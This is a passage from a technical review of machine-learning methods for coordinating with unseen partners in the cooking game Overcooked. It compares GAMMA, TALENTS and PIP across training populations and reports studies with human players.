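GAMMA raised the score for every simulated population, although the gain for MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. But it could not make up for a strategy missing from the population. An onion cook and a tomato cook can spoil each other's soup beyond repair, and CoMeDi avoids including such pairs. As a result, its population never used tomatoes, and neither did the partners GAMMA generated from it. The resulting agent scored over 50 points lower than the one based on MEP, although both used the same loss and learner.

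The last row shows that how closely training partners resemble the test partners can matter more than how many there are. In the tomato kitchen, an imitation based on a few dozen human games was a better training partner than the whole MEP population. Liang and colleagues therefore combined the two sources by centring the random draws on the average embedding of the human recordings and training the decoder further on those recordings. This version scored 91 and 93, the best result in both kitchens, though in the tomato kitchen its lead over the agent trained with the human imitation was not significant.

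They also gave the ego policy the partner's embedding. The policy learned faster at first, but its performance later fell, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder.

### TALENTS: responding to clusters of partners

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, which gives the ego policy a coarser description of its partner. Like GAMMA, TALENTS trains a variational autoencoder, but it then divides the embeddings into clusters. In each training episode, the decoder plays a partner from one cluster, and the ego policy receives the cluster's label. The label raises or lowers the probability of each action, so the policy can learn a different response to each cluster.

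During play, the ego agent doesn't encode the new partner's trajectory, because an unfamiliar trajectory could produce a misleading embedding. Instead, it checks which cluster best predicts the partner's actions. If the partner takes action $a$ after observation $o$, the weight $w_c$ of each of the $K$ clusters changes in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\; p(a \mid z_c, o)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

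Here $z_c$ is an embedding from cluster $c$. The ego agent responds to the cluster with the highest weight. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule. The second step, called fixed share, moves the weights back towards equality, so no weight gets too close to 1 and the ego agent can detect a change in its partner's strategy. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version without this step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

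The paper lists $\alpha = 0.4$, which moves the weights 40 per cent of the way back to equal at each step. An action from ten steps ago then has less than 1 per cent of its original influence, so TALENTS responds mainly to the partner's recent actions and hardly at all to its long-term habits.

The researchers argue that with a completely new partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the most similar known strategy. But the mathematical guarantee for fixed share covers only errors in predicting the partner's actions. As the poker examples showed, the known player who acts most like the new one may require the opposite response.

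### Crossing three populations with three methods

The TALENTS experiments come closest to separating the effect of the population from that of the method. They used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. The three training populations, FCP, MEP and a "preference" population, had 24 policies each. Members of the preference population received extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as washing plates. For each population, the researchers trained ego agents in three ways: directly, with GAMMA, and with TALENTS. The test partners were 12 unseen agents with preferences of the same kind. These are the average scores in two of the four kitchens.

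| Method | Open: FCP | Open: MEP | Open: preference | Ring: FCP | Ring: MEP | Ring: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 427 | 437 | 470 | 289 | 336 | 640 |
| GAMMA | 617 | 682 | 574 | 395 | 369 | 388 |
| TALENTS | 710 | 721 | 842 | 596 | 568 | 648 |

In the Open kitchen, the training method mattered more than the training population. Switching from direct training to TALENTS added at least 280 points, while switching populations under direct training added at most 43. In the Ring kitchen, an agent trained directly with the preference population did almost as well as TALENTS, so a better population largely made up for the simpler method. The preference population had an advantage, though, because the procedure that generated it also generated the test partners.

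In a third kitchen, Forced Coordination, direct training gave the best result with every population. Each player in this kitchen depends on the other. The researchers suspect that GAMMA and TALENTS generated so many unhelpful partners that the ego agent rarely earned a reward to learn from.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on TALENTS, reports the same overall ranking. However, it averages the results over the three populations, so it doesn't show the effect of each one.

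The number of clusters also mattered. In the Open kitchen, TALENTS scored 651 with one cluster (where the label carries no information), 866 with the 11 clusters that a standard clustering criterion selected, and 649 with 16. Telling partners apart can therefore help a good deal, but using more clusters isn't always better.

One preliminary comparison goes against the population view. E3T has no separate training population. Its ego agent trains with a partner that mixes the ego agent's policy with random actions, and learns to predict that partner's actions. E3T averaged 549 points, behind TALENTS at 606 but well ahead of GAMMA at 374 and direct training at 344.

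### Predicting a partner that is out of sight

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues combined a better partner generator with a loss for modelling the partner. Their method, PIP (Predicting Intention of Partner), generates training partners with the student encoder's decoder, described earlier. The ego agent also has a second recurrent memory, which learns to predict roughly where the partner is, where it will be up to 20 steps later and how it will act. The policy also takes this memory as input, but the policy's loss doesn't train it.

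The main test was a cooking game in which each agent sees only a 7-by-7 window. All versions below started from the same 24 MEP policies and played with 12 unseen partners.

| | GAMMA's generator | Improved generator |
|---|---|---|
| Without partner predictions | 163 | 182 |
| With partner predictions | 183 | 249 |

The partner predictions added 20 points with GAMMA's generator and 67 with the improved one. The difference between these gains is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not certain. If it is real, the population and the loss each matter more when the other is good, so neither has a fixed effect. The improved generator also makes their effects harder to separate, because Yang and colleagues got more useful partners from the same 24 policies by changing a loss.

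How they added the prediction loss also mattered. When they trained GAMMA's ordinary policy memory to predict the partner's location and current action, the score fell from 163 to 89. Enlarging the policy network without this loss gave 146. The prediction targets differed somewhat from PIP's, but the result supports the suggestion in *JaxAHT* that an extra loss can interfere with learning from reward.

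*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, May 2026) proposes putting teammate embeddings in a world model, a learned simulator in which an agent can practise. The simulator would represent the environment and the teammate in separate parts of its state, so the agent could practise with different simulated partners. The paper describes an architecture and a plan for testing it but reports no results.

### What tests with people add

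Trained test partners often come from a procedure similar to the one that produced the training population, but human partners don't. An ego agent can therefore do well with an imitation of a person without doing well with real people. Liang and colleagues tested ego agents in Counter Circuit with a network that imitated people. An agent trained with another such network did at least as well as the version of GAMMA that used human data. When the partners were real people, the agent trained with the imitation scored 54 and GAMMA scored 91.

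Participants' scores in this study also rose as they played more games, and about half described themselves as Overcooked novices. People may compensate for a bad partner by doing the work themselves, which makes the agents' scores more alike. Ratings can show differences between agents that scores do not. When the training partners came from models imitating people, the GAMMA agent scored lower in the tomato kitchen than the agent trained directly, but participants rated it more favourably.

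TALENTS and PIP also did well with people. In the TALENTS study, 119 people played a four-minute game with each of three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or the directly trained agent, though TALENTS was trained without human data. The researchers had to slow the agents down, because the game accepts ten actions a second and people make three or four.

Yang and colleagues had 66 people play two-minute games. Average scores were 476 with PIP, 356 with GAMMA and 370 with GOAT, a variant of GAMMA that searches for partners the ego agent handles badly. Forty-eight participants liked PIP best.

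These studies compare complete methods, so they can't show whether the population or the loss produced the improvement. Teiletche and colleagues have tested only artificial partners and say a study with people is still needed.

### Separating the population from the loss

A controlled experiment would vary how often a particular behaviour appears in training. In the tomato kitchen, for example, researchers could build populations of 24 partners with similar skills, in which none, one, six or 12 use tomatoes. On each population, they would train four versions of the same encoder and policy, using a reconstruction loss, a contrastive loss, a reward-prediction loss or no separate loss, and then test every ego agent with new partners who use tomatoes.

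The population view predicts that all four versions will fail if no training partner uses tomatoes. The populations with a few tomato users would test the reply. If the ego agent needs only one tomato user among 24 partners with one loss but 12 with another, the loss determines whether it learns from rare behaviour. With 20 training runs per combination, the experiment would take 320 runs.

A broader version could test each of these losses with several ways of generating training partners. *JaxAHT* already includes LIAM, MeLIBA and plain PPO, along with several teammate generators. One of these generators, LBRDiv, looks for the smallest set of teammates that covers the possibilities, which would help to separate the effect of a population's variety from the effect of its size. The test partners should come from a procedure that none of the training populations used, and agents trained with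 the most successful combinations should then play with people.
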